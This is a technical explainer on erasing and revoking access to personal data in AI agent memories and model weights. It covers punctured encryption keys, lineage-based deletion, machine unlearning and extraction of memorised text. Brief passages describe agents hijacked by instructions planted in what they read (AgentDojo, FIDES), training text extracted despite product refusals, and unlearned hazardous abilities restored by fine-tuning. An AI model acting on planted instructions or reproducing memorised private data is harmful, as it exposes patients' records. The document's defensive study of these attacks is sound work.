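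The software does not have to find the summary or its copies in last night's backup. Each derived memory also has its own tag, so the clinic could instead puncture the function at 110 to get rid of a faulty summary and keep all three rows.

A search has to compare many embeddings at once, so Linera encrypts them in groups, using a key that depends on the keys of all the memories in the group. Just before a puncture, the software decrypts the affected groups, and afterwards it rebuilds them without the forgotten embeddings. Old versions of those groups become unreadable along with Ben's row.

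Ameur and colleagues prove that this protects the forgotten contents even from an attacker who later obtains the current secret and every file the system ever stored, provided the underlying hash and encryption methods are sound. The attacker still learns each item's size and creation time, and which items were derived from which, because Linera stores this lineage unencrypted. For example, the attacker could see that a forgotten item had contributed to 12 memories.

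The proof does not cover an attacker who has a copy of *S* from before the puncture, so the clinic must keep *S* out of its ordinary backups, as Boneh and Lipton had to protect the file of keys for their tapes. Ameur and colleagues argue that the operator of a memory could show that no key to the forgotten data exists anywhere. That seems too strong, because an operator who had kept the old secret could make the same claim, and nobody could check it.

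The puncture also does not remove Ben's row from a context that is already open, so the agent could still answer questions about him until its session ended. But it should not be able to save a new memory from that context, because Linera would need Ben's key to encrypt the memory.

### Everything in the context counts as a parent

If the software fails to list Ben's row among the summary's parents, the puncture has no effect on the summary. Linera therefore counts everything in the model's context when it writes, including older messages and memories retrieved by search, as a parent. The software only has to record what it put in the prompt, without judging which items influenced the model. Ameur and colleagues added this record-keeping to mem0 with about 140 lines of code.

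They justify the rule with a short proof. A model's output depends only on its context, its weights and the random choices it makes while generating text. If a memory does not descend from Ben's row, none of its parents can either, or the memory itself would. If those parents contain nothing that depends on his row, then neither does the new memory. Applying this to each memory in the order the agent wrote them shows that nothing outside the row's descendants can depend on the row's contents.

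The proof assumes that the sources are independent, but real records often are not. If Ada is married to Ben and her record mentions his insulin, that mention survives when the clinic forgets Ben's row. If the agent fetched Ben's row on Monday and again on Wednesday, the clinic would have to forget both results, unless the software had given them the same tag. The model's weights may also contain the information. No puncture can reach an email that the agent sent before noon. Ameur and colleagues name all three gaps (weights, repetition in other sources and earlier copies) as limits that no storage scheme can remove. Their software can also miss a parent if a tool reads the memory without going through the software.

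They also tried a looser rule that counts as sources only the three context items whose embeddings are closest to the new memory's. This erases much less, but it can miss a source that the model has worked into a longer summary.

### The test with planted secrets

Ameur and colleagues tested Linera on ten long conversations from LoCoMo, a standard benchmark for memory. They added 71 messages containing invented secrets, such as a door code and a building manager's name. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, then wrote a memory of each session, consisting of a summary and a list of facts. Before each session, the software gave the model the most similar earlier memories.

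The researchers asked the system to forget the 71 messages. They then acted as an attacker who had every file and the current keys.

| Method | Secrets recovered, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 |
| A separate key for each item | 67 |
| One key for every five sessions, replaced after a deletion | 67 |
| Linera, counting the three closest items as parents | 13 |
| Linera, counting the whole context | 0 |

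A secret counted as "recovered" even if the attacker only picked the true sentence out of 100 candidates using a stored embedding, or found a memory that mentioned the topic, such as a door code. With separate keys, the attacker could read the exact secret in 60 cases. With Linera's looser rule, the attacker learned only the topic in all 13 cases.

Linera's score of zero follows from its design, so the test mainly confirms that the program works as intended. The invented secrets also suited the proof, because each appeared in only one source. The score of 67 for separate keys is more informative. Separate keys made the deleted messages and their leftovers on disk unreadable, but the model had already copied most of the secrets into memories that had their own keys. A smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters copied fewer secrets, and 22 of 35 still leaked with separate keys.

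In a trial with 60 messages, mem0's own delete function removed 20 memories but left six secrets in its history database. With Linera, the attacker found none of the secrets, but only three of the 130 memories were still readable.

### How much else disappears

The loss of so many other memories is Linera's main cost. Suppose users ask the system to forget a random share *p* of the sources, and a memory has *f* sources behind it, counting those that reached it through earlier memories. The memory survives only if none of its *f* sources is forgotten:

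chance of survival ≈ (1 − *p*)ᶠ

If users forget 1% of the sources, a memory with four sources has a 96.1% chance of surviving (0.99⁴), and a memory with 180 sources has a 16.4% chance (0.99¹⁸⁰). The expected loss is 3.9% of four-source memories and 83.6% of 180-source memories.

Ameur and colleagues measured both situations. When the model wrote each memory from four consecutive messages and saw no earlier memories, each memory had 3.8 sources on average, and forgetting 1% of the messages erased 3.8% of the memories. When it wrote from whole sessions and also saw earlier memories, each memory had 181.5 sources on average, and forgetting 1% of the messages erased 73.0% of the memories.

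The second loss is about ten percentage points below the worked value of 83.6%, mainly because *f* varies widely between memories. A memory from early in a conversation has few sources behind it, while a late one can have hundreds. Suppose half the memories have 60 sources and half have 300, which is still 180 on average. Then 54.7% of the first half and 4.9% of the second half survive, so 70.2% of all the memories are lost. Having 120 fewer sources than average raises a memory's chance of surviving much more than having 120 extra lowers it, because a memory with 180 sources already has little chance.

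When the researchers averaged the formula over the actual values of *f*, it predicted a loss of 77.2%. The remaining difference may be chance, because they tried only three random selections of messages and many memories share the same sources. With short windows, every memory has about four sources, so a single calculated value is almost exactly right.

When the smaller model wrote memories from whole sessions, forgetting a single message erased 58 derived memories on average and 234 in the worst case.

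### Rebuilding memories and writing from less

The clinic can replace the lost summary by having the model write a new one from Ada's and Chloe's rows, which are still readable. Ameur and colleagues call this re-derivation. The new summary draws only on those two rows, so it should contain nothing that depended on Ben's. The clinic must still have the source rows, so this would not work for an agent that kept its notes and discarded the original messages.

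To measure the effect, the researchers had the model answer questions from its derived memories. They used only questions whose evidence was not covered by users' requests to forget. The scores in the table measure how closely the words of the answers matched the correct ones, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| How the model wrote its memories | Nothing forgotten | 1% forgotten | 1% forgotten, then rebuilt | 10% forgotten | 10% forgotten, then rebuilt |
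|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From whole sessions | 27.8 | 13.8 | 27.9 | 2.0 | 27.3 |
| From four messages at a time | 31.8 | 30.7 | 31.8 | 26.6 | 31.9 |

Rebuilding restored answer quality in every case. After 1% of the messages were lost, the model had to summarise 169 sessions again, which took 19 minutes on one graphics processor. With four-message windows, it had to rewrite only 57 windows.

Short windows also gave better answers when nobody had asked for anything to be forgotten, so they look like the better choice. But they require more calls to the model, 214 instead of 38 for two of the conversations. A model that sees four messages at a time also cannot record a pattern that emerges over months of appointments, and questions about individual facts would not reveal that weakness.

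Without Linera, short windows can let an attacker recover more secrets. The smaller model copied secrets word for word more often when it wrote from less text. With separate keys, the attacker recovered all 11 secrets in one set of conversations when the model wrote from two messages at a time, but only seven when it wrote from whole sessions.

The computing overhead is small by comparison. In a store of a million items, each with few descendants, Linera took 0.28 milliseconds to write an item and about 9 milliseconds to forget one. A search took a third of a second, because the program compared the question with every embedding. After 100 punctures, the stored secret had grown to 95 kilobytes. The software can shrink it back to a single seed by re-encrypting everything still readable, which took a minute.

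### Deleting by lineage without keys

Other systems record the same kind of lineage but use it to delete or hide memories, without making keys depend on one another. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* presents DeLLM, which deletes a message and everything linked to it in the system's record of contexts. To limit how much it must delete, DeLLM gives the model only the five most relevant earlier messages instead of the most recent ones.

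*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) puts more emphasis on repair. The system first withdraws every descendant of a deleted item, so that no agent can use one while repairs are under way. It then estimates the value of rebuilding each descendant and the work required, and chooses the best combination to rebuild. It can rebuild a report that draws on a withdrawn summary, for example, only if it also rebuilds the summary. A rebuilt descendant returns to use once it passes a set of checks.

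In six existing memory systems, between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected memories stayed usable after a deletion, a correction or a change to a tool. Zhao and colleagues' system reduced this to zero. After deletions, however, it restored only 22.4% of the memories it might have repaired on one benchmark and 5.1% on another. Attempting every possible repair restored only slightly more, 24.6% and 5.5%, so most of the loss came from the deletion itself.

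These results depend on a complete record of lineage. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the links, 17.7% of the affected memories stayed usable, and when they removed 5%, 61.8% did. A single missing link can hide everything the agent wrote further down the chain. Linera has the same weakness, because a key cannot depend on a parent that nobody recorded. Saleh and colleagues, whose experiments had complete lineage by design, describe deletion by lineage as an idealised upper bound. Ding and colleagues point out that a system that condenses its memories without recording their sources destroys the trail that a deletion would follow. The clinic therefore has to start recording lineage before the agent writes its first summary.

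Some systems erase less by keeping anything that still has a supporting source. *Stashbird* (2026) stores facts as links between people and things, along with the conversations that support each link. If Ben's row and Ada's row both record that the two are married, deleting Ben's row removes one source but keeps the link. Linera would erase a memory of the marriage if the agent wrote it with both rows in its context. *Stashbird*'s approach preserves more, but a person whose details are gone stays in the store as an empty entry if other entries still connect to it.

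For a session that is still running, *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) proposes rerunning part of the agent's work without the forgotten item. If the agent has taken *T* steps and the item entered at step *τ*, exact forgetting requires repeating at least *T* − *τ* + 1 steps, unless the item's influence can be traced word by word. If Ben's row entered at step 150 of 200, the agent would have to repeat 51 steps. In tests, the partial rerun gave results indistinguishable from those of a complete restart, while the model processed as little as a ninth as much text. The clinic could use this method together with Linera, which does not deal with open contexts.

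Systems that delete without keys also depend on the store to remove every copy, and a thief who finds an old backup can read everything in it. With Linera, the operator must handle one small secret honestly and carefully at the moment of the puncture, after which old backups no longer matter.

### Erasing for everyone or revoking for one reader

After a puncture, no one who uses the same memory can read the summary. That is right if Ben has asked the clinic to erase his data. If the clinic only wants to stop the scheduling agent from reading about him, a puncture is a mistake, because the agent that works for Ben's doctor loses the summary too. The clinic also can't reverse a puncture, though it could restore access to an ordinary row by issuing a new wrapped key.

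A gatekeeper can use lineage to withdraw a derived memory from one reader. In Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, the software labels each memory with the agents that contributed to it and the resources they used. An agent working for a user can read the memory only if both of these conditions hold at that moment:

agents that contributed ⊆ agents the user may use

resources they used ⊆ resources the reading agent may use

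The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. If the clinic treats each patient's row as a resource and removes Ben's row from the scheduling agent's list, that agent loses access to the summary at its next search. The doctor's agent keeps its access, and the clinic can restore the scheduling agent's access by putting Ben's row back on the list.

*MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead determines a memory's permitted readers when an agent writes it. Only agents that may read all of the memory's sources may read the memory. If the sources have no reader in common, the agent that wrote the memory can still read it. In 450 test cases with a revoked source, the system never approved an action that relied on that source, while seven other methods approved between 24% and 48%. But revoking a source in this system closes it to every reader, so the test did not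 cover cases where one agent loses access and another keeps it. The tasks were also synthetic, and no action had real effects.

A gatekeeper has to apply its rules on every route to the data. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested a commercial memory service used by several organisations' agents. The service kept the organisations' memories separate, but an agent could read a memory belonging to another agent in the same organisation by requesting it by its identification number. The operator fixed this during the study. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for memories shared by several people, tests usefulness, access control and forgetting together, and concludes that current agents are far from reliable in such settings.

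The clinic could combine Linera with access for individual readers by giving each reader a separate secret. It would encrypt each memory once with a random key, then wrap that key for every reader who may read all of the memory's parents:

reader's wrapping key = H(the reader's own keys to all the parents ‖ F(the reader's secret, the memory's tag))

The clinic would revoke the scheduling agent's access to Ben's row by puncturing only that agent's secret. The agent would lose access to the row, the summary and the weekly report, while the doctor's agent could still read all three. With 50 readers and 2,229 memories (the number of memories in the 7-billion-parameter test), the clinic would store up to 111,450 wrapped keys.

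This sketch has a serious weakness. An agent that held its own secret could copy it before the puncture, so a key service would have to hold the secrets for all the agents. A thief who broke into that service after noon would find the scheduling agent's secret punctured but could still use the doctor's secret to read the summary. No arrangement of keys can protect the summary from someone who steals the keys of a reader who may still open it. If one service holds all the secrets, the clinic gains little over a much simpler gatekeeper that checks lineage. The extra keys are worthwhile only if the clinic stores different readers' secrets in different places.

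A more practical option is to give each agent a separate memory with its own Linera secret. The clinic could then puncture the scheduling agent's memory without affecting the doctor's agent. But the agents would no longer learn from each other's work. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls this a common dilemma, since existing frameworks either share all memories and leak private information, or isolate each agent's memory and stop knowledge from passing between them.

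Separate memories suit the clinic fairly well, because a scheduling agent has little need for a doctor's notes. But if the scheduling agent sends its summary to a billing agent, the billing agent's memory stores it as a new source with a new tag, and puncturing the scheduling agent's memory does not affect that copy. To reach the copy, the scheduling agent's software would have to send the summary's lineage with the text, and the clinic would have to puncture the billing agent's memory as well.

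## What can be done once the data has been trained into a model?

Software can lock or delete a summary of Ben's row because the summary is stored as a separate item, unlike what a model learns from the row during training.

Reading the row did not change the model's weights, so the clinic only has to take the agent's transcript off the list if the training run that was to use it has not started. Withdrawal is harder if the clinic or a supplier has already used the transcript for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller collection of text. Organisations do this with their own records to make general models better at specialised work. Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, warn that a fine-tuned model can memorise examples and reveal them in answer to harmless questions.

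### Why weights have no rows

A model learns from text in small batches. For each batch, the training program measures how badly the model predicts the text, which is called the loss. It then works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss on this batch

The gradient is the list of those effects, one for each weight. A batch containing Ben's transcript can therefore change every weight that the program is training, and thousands of other transcripts change the same weights.

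The clinic could record the change from Ben's batch and subtract it later, but this would not remove his influence, because the program calculated every later gradient from weights that his data had already altered. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, add that training involves a lot of randomness, such as the order of the batches, so two runs on the same data can produce different weights. They knew of no way to measure how one example had affected the weights of a large network. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes it as nearly impossible to separate restricted knowledge from a model's general abilities without making the model worse.

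A row key works because the ciphertext of Ben's row is in one place and contains nobody else's record. A trained model has no separate group of weights for his row that could be encrypted with its own key.

Bourtoule and colleagues set a strict standard for unlearning. If the clinic trains a model on Ben's data and then unlearns the data, each possible final model must be exactly as likely as if the clinic had never used his data. Ben cannot check this by inspecting the weights, because many different sets of weights could result either way. He would have to trust the clinic's procedure or have someone audit it.

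### Retraining without the data

Retraining from scratch without Ben's transcript meets this standard, but it can be expensive. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, used 512 graphics processors for three days to train a fairly small model with 7 billion weights. If Ben's data entered only during fine-tuning, the clinic can repeat just the fine-tuning on the original model without it.

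Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to repeat even less, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. Suppose the clinic has 100,000 transcripts:

1. It divides them into 20 shards of 5,000 and trains a separate model on each shard.
2. It divides each shard into 50 slices of 100. It trains on the first slice, then on the first two, and so on, saving the weights before it adds each slice.
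3. When someone uses the system, it combines the predictions of all 20 models, for example by majority vote.

If Ben's transcript is in slice 40 of one shard, it hasn't affected the other 19 models. The clinic deletes the transcript, loads the weights saved before slice 40 and continues from there. With the same number of passes at each stage, this takes 40 + 41 + ... + 50 = 495 units of work. Training the whole shard took 1 + 2 + ... + 50 = 1,275 units, and all 20 shards took 25,500, so the clinic repeats about 2% of the original training. Most of the saving comes from dividing the data into shards, since for a transcript in a random slice, slicing saves only about a third of the work on the affected shard.

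The saving shrinks quickly as more people ask for deletion. If the clinic handles *K* requests together, with *N* transcripts in *S* shards, and ignores the slices:

expected transcripts to train on again = *N* × (1 − (1 − 1/*S*)ᴷ) − *K*

One request requires retraining on 4,999 transcripts, eight require retraining on about 33,650, and 60 require retraining on about 95,300, because by then nearly every shard has lost at least one transcript. The table compares this formula with the results that Bourtoule and colleagues reported for 20 shards of 50 slices each.

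| Data | Requests | Speed-up from shards alone, by the formula | Reported speed-up with slices | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 8 | 3.0 times | 4.63 times | Under 2 points |
| Photographs of house numbers | 18 | 1.7 times | 2.45 times | Under 2 points |
| ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 categories | 39 | 1.2 times | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

The formula suggests that the speed-ups differ mainly because the number of requests differs. Accuracy fell on ImageNet because each model saw too few examples of each category. Starting from an already trained model helped. In a test with 100 categories, the correct answer was among the model's top five guesses almost as often with ten shards as without shards, a gap of less than one percentage point. This is encouraging for fine-tuning, which also starts from a trained model.

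The clinic would need to group transcripts into shards by patient. If Ben appears in 12 transcripts spread at random over 20 shards, removing him affects about nine shards on average, but only one if the clinic keeps his transcripts together. A session about Ada, Ben and Chloe belongs with all three patients' transcripts, so some overlap is unavoidable. The clinic would also have to store up to 1,000 sets of saved weights, delete those trained on Ben's slice, and keep everyone else's transcripts for as long as it might need to retrain.

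SISA's majority voting suits classification better than text generation. Researchers still use SISA for classification, and *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) applies it to removing whole categories from image classifiers.

### Adjusting the trained model

Approximate unlearning avoids retraining by adjusting the finished model. In a typical method, the program trains the model a little further to make this quantity as small as possible:

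loss on data to keep − *λ* × loss on data to forget

The number *λ* sets how strongly the program pushes the model to forget. For each word, or piece of a word, the loss is −log of the probability the model gave it. If the model gives "insulin" a probability of 0.9 after the words "Ben takes", the loss is 0.1, and lowering the probability to 0.01 raises the loss to 4.6. Because of the minus sign in the formula, the program lowers the total by making the model worse at predicting Ben's data. The other term penalizes damage to everything else.

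Gradient ascent trains the model to make the text it should forget less likely, with no term to preserve its performance on other data, and it can ruin the model. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes smaller updates as that text becomes less likely. Another method trains the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the data.

None of these objectives requires the resulting model to match one that was never trained on Ben's data. They reward the model for not producing certain text, which it can do by suppressing an answer that the weights still contain. Removed knowledge and suppressed knowledge can therefore look the same in an ordinary test. Researchers try to tell them apart by changing the model slightly and checking whether the answer returns.

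### Further training

*BLADE* (2026) describes one of the more successful recent methods. An AI judge scored it 0.97 out of 1 on questions about fictional authors, using a measure that combines forgetting with answer quality on the remaining data. The next best method, PDU, scored 0.83. Both methods did worse when the researchers trained unlearned models on the forgotten data again for one pass.

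This test is hard to interpret without comparing the result to a model retrained without the data, because training on the data would also teach it to a model that had never seen it. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models treated with gradient ascent, NPO and "I don't know" training quickly recovered the forgotten data. The paper's own method resisted recovery better than these, but not as well as retraining.

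A stricter test is to retrain the model on only part of the forgotten data. A clinic could have a model unlearn 100 patients' records, retrain it on 50 of them, and ask it about the other 50. If the model can now answer, and the first 50 records give no clues about the rest, the knowledge must have remained in the weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which leading methods failed this kind of test, with recovery rates above 88%.

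A model can also recover forgotten data without being given any part of it. According to *KUDA* (2026), fine-tuning on the data the model was supposed to keep can be enough. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), describes tests of RMU, a method that disrupts a model's internal signals on dangerous topics. In one test, fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities. In another, researchers removed certain patterns from the internal signals without changing the weights, and accuracy on questions about dangerous biology returned to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. The survey reports the conclusion that unlearning, like ordinary safety training, mostly hides knowledge instead of removing it.

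### Compression

Unlearning can also come undone by accident, when someone compresses the model. Developers often store weights with fewer digits so that a model takes up less memory, which is called quantization. *QUAIL* (2026) explains the effect using evenly spaced steps. With *N* bits for each weight:

step = (largest weight − smallest weight) / 2ᴺ

Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest of a fixed set of values. If the weights run from −0.08 to 0.08 and each is stored in four bits, those values are 0.01 apart. If unlearning changed a weight from 0.0312 to 0.0314, both would round to 0.03 and the change would be lost.

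The changes in real models are even smaller. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) estimates that unlearning changes each weight of an 8-billion-weight model by about 0.000001, while the steps of a common four-bit format are about 0.00084 apart. If the weights are spread evenly between steps, only about one in 840 moves to a different step, and the rest round to their old values. In the paper's tests, models regained some of the forgotten knowledge after compression, by 0.06 to 0.07 on the paper's scale, with every gradient-based unlearning method.

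The paper addresses this by finding the small part of the model that holds a given fact and concentrating the change there. Putting the same overall change into 80,000 of the 8 billion weights would make each weight's change about 316 times larger. That is still less than half a step, so the method also sets a minimum size for each change.

Other methods have had mixed results after compression. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested its method on news articles and books, with lower scores meaning better forgetting. After four-bit compression, the score for reciting the forgotten news articles rose from 1.10 to 5.79, and the score for knowing their contents rose from 19.37 to 28.80. For books, both scores fell. The paper concludes that forgetting largely survived, which seems fair for recitation but generous for knowledge of the news.

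A clinic that has removed Ben's data from a model through unlearning should test the compressed version it will run. Even a good result would not show that his data is gone, because unlearning can hold after the model is compressed and still fail after further training.

### Getting memorised text out of a model

A model has memorised a passage if its weights make that exact passage very likely. Extraction means getting the model to produce it. The usual test, described in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), is to give the model 50 tokens of a training document and check whether it continues with the next 50.

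Safeguards on commercial models do not reliably prevent the extraction of training data. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) extracted varying amounts of copyrighted book text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, all released in 2025. Newer models have replaced these, but the result shows that a product's refusals can hide text that its weights still hold.

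Output that matches the training data is not always evidence of memorisation. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that capable models will repeat almost any passage placed in the prompt, including one they were not trained on. Researchers therefore need to run the same test on similar text from outside the training data.

Shi and colleagues made a comparison of this kind with 10,000 documents about mathematics. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of a document, let it continue ten times, and counted the document as extracted if any attempt was at least 90% similar to the original. A model trained on the documents reproduced 1.6% of them, while a model trained without them still reproduced 0.1%, because some text is predictable. The difference of about 150 documents may be tolerable for mathematics but would be serious for patient records. For sensitive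 data, Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy, a training method that adds noise to limit the influence of any one example. Bourtoule and colleagues note that this influence never reaches zero, so differential privacy does not replace unlearning.

A model may retain a lot of information from its training data even if it doesn't reproduce any of it when prompted. Shaaban and Elmahallawy fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Direct extraction recovered none of the personal information. But when the researchers blanked out a name and gave the model 50 candidates, it ranked the right one highest 65.8% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing. Masking personal details before training reduced the model's success rate to 6.25%.

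Masking helped less against someone who only wanted to know whether a particular case was in the training data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is certainty, a test of this on a small Llama model scored 0.689 without protection, 0.628 with masking and 0.503 with differential privacy. If the clinic trained a model only on diabetic patients, knowing that Ben's record was included would reveal his diagnosis.

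### Keeping each owner's data in a separate part

Developers can make removal much easier if they plan for it before training. In FlexOlmo, the system that Shi and colleagues built, every data owner trains a separate part of the model, called an expert:

1. A developer trains a model on public data.
2. Each owner makes a copy of certain blocks of that model and trains only the copy on their own data. The original blocks stay fixed beside it, so that the copy learns to work with them.
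3. The developer combines all the experts. A router scores each expert for each token of text and uses the best few.

An owner withdraws by having the developer delete their expert and its entry in the router. No other expert trained on that owner's data, so the removal is complete. When the researchers removed the expert trained on news, the model became worse at writing news but hardly changed on other tasks.

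The division reduced quality somewhat. In a smaller test with four experts, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 points, compared with 51.5 for a model trained on all the data at once using twice the computing. The full version averaged 52.4 when the developer adjusted the router after combining the experts, and 51.3 without that step. The adjustment might leave a faint trace of one expert in the router's entries for the others, so an owner who wants a strict guarantee could ask the developer to skip it.

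A cheaper kind of separable part is an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that modifies a fixed model. The most common kind, LoRA, leaves a large table of weights *W* unchanged and adds the product of two narrow tables:

modified weights = *W* + *B* × *A*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If *A* and *B* have a width of eight, they contain 65,536 numbers together, or 0.4% as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

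*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) trained one adapter for each group of documents with the same access rules. In tests on half-finished documents, the Mistral model with the right adapter was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 1.9 equally likely tokens at each step, compared with 28.2 without it. To remove a document, the owner retrains only the adapter that was trained on it.

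Users with several permissions are harder to serve. In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) compared three ways to give a user access to two sets of data at once. On factual questions, answers were more accurate with the right adapters than with the wrong ones by 20 percentage points when they ran both adapters and averaged the results, 18 when they merged the adapters, and 59 when they trained a new adapter on both sets.

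Training an adapter on each combination of data sets gives the best answers but makes erasure harder. Ten data sets have up to 1,023 combinations, and each set belongs to 512 of them, so erasing one patient could mean retraining 512 adapters. Jayaraman and colleagues expect real organisations to need far fewer. *AC-LoRA* (Lazier et al., 2025) avoids training for combinations by choosing adapters according to the user's permissions and the question, then merging their responses.

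### How closely this resembles revoking a key

Shaaban and Elmahallawy's system, LOCKET, uses what they call a key, a secret token that permitted users put at the start of the prompt. The owner trains one adapter on the original data and another on a version with personal details masked. A small program called a gate selects the first adapter if the token is present and the second if it isn't. Later text in the prompt cannot change the choice, because the gate checks only the first position. In a test on company emails, the attack with candidate answers identified 77.8% of dates with the token and 22% without it.

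The owner revokes a token by replacing it and retraining the gate, without changing either adapter. But the token does not decrypt anything, and anyone who copies the revealing adapter's file can use it without the gate. LOCKET is therefore closer to a gatekeeper than to a row key. So is Permissioned LLMs, which relies on a surrounding system to establish who the user is.

| Design | Separate part | To stop one reader | To erase Ben's data |
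|---|---|---|---|
| FlexOlmo | One expert per data owner | Leave out the expert when answering that reader | Retrain the clinic's expert |
| AdapterSwap | One adapter per group of documents | Take the adapter off the reader's permitted list | Retrain each adapter that used his data |
| Permissioned LLMs, trained on combinations | One adapter per combination of permissions | Switch the reader to another adapter | Retrain every adapter that used his data |
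| LOCKET | A revealing adapter and a masked one | Replace the token and give the new one to the other users | Retrain both adapters |

The clinic could add real keys by encrypting each adapter's file and having a key service release the key to the server that runs the model. Destroying that key would have the same effect as destroying a row key, although a server that had already loaded the adapter could keep using it until the server restarted.

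However, the adapter is usually trained on many patients' data. A separate adapter for each patient would solve this, but each would learn from very little text, and the agent could not use it to learn anything that holds across patients. If the clinic wants the agent to look up facts about Ben, it would be better to leave them in his row.

### After the weights have been released

All these remedies depend on the clinic or its supplier controlling the weights. If a developer has published them, people can keep the old files whatever the developer does afterwards. A retrained model protects Ben only from people who use the new version, and someone with both versions might compare them to learn what the developer removed.

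Releasing a model after approximate unlearning is also risky, because anyone who downloads it can train it further. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* warns that a small amount of fine-tuning can easily reverse the unlearning. Training a model to use certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password has the same weakness. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* that earlier researchers recovered locked abilities with a few examples and without the password.

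El Feghali and colleagues put the secret in the arrangement of the weights instead. Their key is a list of positions to swap between layers, affecting about 5% of the weights. Without the key, the published file works as an ordinary model. Someone with the key can make the swaps and get a second model with private knowledge.

The developer has to plan for both arrangements of the weights from the start, because shuffling the weights of a finished model destroys what it learned. The developer first trains both arrangements together on public data, then trains only the movable weights on the private data, with the key applied, while penalising any change in the public version's behaviour. In a test with a model of 180 million weights, the keyed version learned all 400 invented personal facts and the public version could state none of them. A model with 650 million weights learned Spanish only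 in its keyed version. Both models are tiny by current standards, so it is unclear how well the method would work at full scale.

The design controls who can unlock the private knowledge, but a key cannot be revoked because it works on every copy of the published file and there is no server to reject it. If one of 50 authorised users leaves, the developer can publish new weights that need a different key, but the person who left can keep using the old file with the old key.

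## How can exposure be limited before access has to be revoked?

The clinic has to limit what the agent reads before revocation, because revoking access does not reduce the number of patients whose data the clinic must trace through contexts, summaries and caches. That number is one if the agent has read only Ben's row by noon, and 10,000 if it has read the whole table.

### A bound on exposure

A simple formula gives the most rows an agent can have read by the time it loses access:

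rows exposed ≤ read rate × time with access

The clinic can also set a read quota, a maximum number of rows per session or per day. The smaller of the two limits then applies.

Suppose the agent can read five rows a second, and the clinic grants access at nine and revokes it at noon. The formula gives 5 × 10,800 = 54,000, so the agent could read all 10,000 rows before noon, and would need only 33 minutes. A receptionist who opens one record a minute could read 180. If the clinic grants access for two minutes at a time, the agent can read at most 600 rows per grant. To match a quota of 80 rows a day, a time limit would have to end the agent's access after 16 seconds. A quota therefore protects much better than an early expiry against a reader this fast.

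This bound covers what the agent reads before it loses access, while Parakhin's formula counts the tool calls it makes after a revocation. The two overlap when a revocation takes effect late. If the agent's token still works for five minutes after the revocation, the agent can read up to 1,500 more rows, unless it reaches its quota first.

The quota has to count rows rather than calls, because a single call can return the whole table. The program that decrypts the rows should keep the count, where the agent cannot change it, and should include rows read by sub-agents. Even then, a hijacked agent could use its 80 rows on the patients with the most sensitive records. A quota can also block legitimate work. If Dr Lund is ill and the agent has to move 100 appointments, someone has to raise the limit.

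### One row for each task

The clinic can limit exposure further by letting the agent decrypt only the row that its current task needs. When Ben telephones to move his appointment, the booking system opens a task and has the key service grant the agent access to his row until the task ends. The booking system has to select the row, because planted instructions could lead the model to select a different one. With cell keys like Membrane's, the clinic could grant access to just Ben's telephone number and appointment time.

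This works badly when nobody knows in advance which row the task needs. To find patients who have missed an insulin check, something has to search the whole table. An ordinary database program could run the search and pass the matching rows to the agent one at a time, but somebody would have to write it beforehand. The agent could no longer explore the data freely, which is often the reason for using an agent.

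### Placeholders

For many tasks, the model does not need to see the data. To send Ben a reminder, for example, it only has to specify that the message should go to his number. The software can give the model a placeholder, such as "#ben_phone", and substitute the real number when it calls the messaging tool.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues describe FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses placeholders in this way. They tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and Slack tasks in which attackers plant instructions in what the agent reads. With GPT-4o, an ordinary agent completed an average of 84.3% of the tasks across the four areas, while an agent that could only pass placeholders around completed 46.5%. The placeholder agent failed mainly where the next step depended on the hidden value, such as when a user asked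 it to carry out the tasks on a to-do list. None of the planted attacks worked against it, while 152 worked against the ordinary agent.

In these tests FIDES hid text that an attacker might have written, and the same mechanism would hide a private telephone number. But FIDES keeps the hidden value in its own memory once a tool returns it. If the clinic revoked access to Ben's row at 12:00, a placeholder created at 11:00 would presumably still work at 15:00. The clinic could avoid this by having the placeholder refer to the row, so that the messaging tool has to request the key just before sending. The messaging company would receive the number either way.

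### Answers instead of rows

When the agent's next step does depend on the data, another program can read the row and return only an answer. In FIDES, a second model with no tools reads the hidden value and replies in a fixed form, such as a yes or no, or one item from a list. The scheduling agent could ask whether Ben needs an appointment before nine without learning why.

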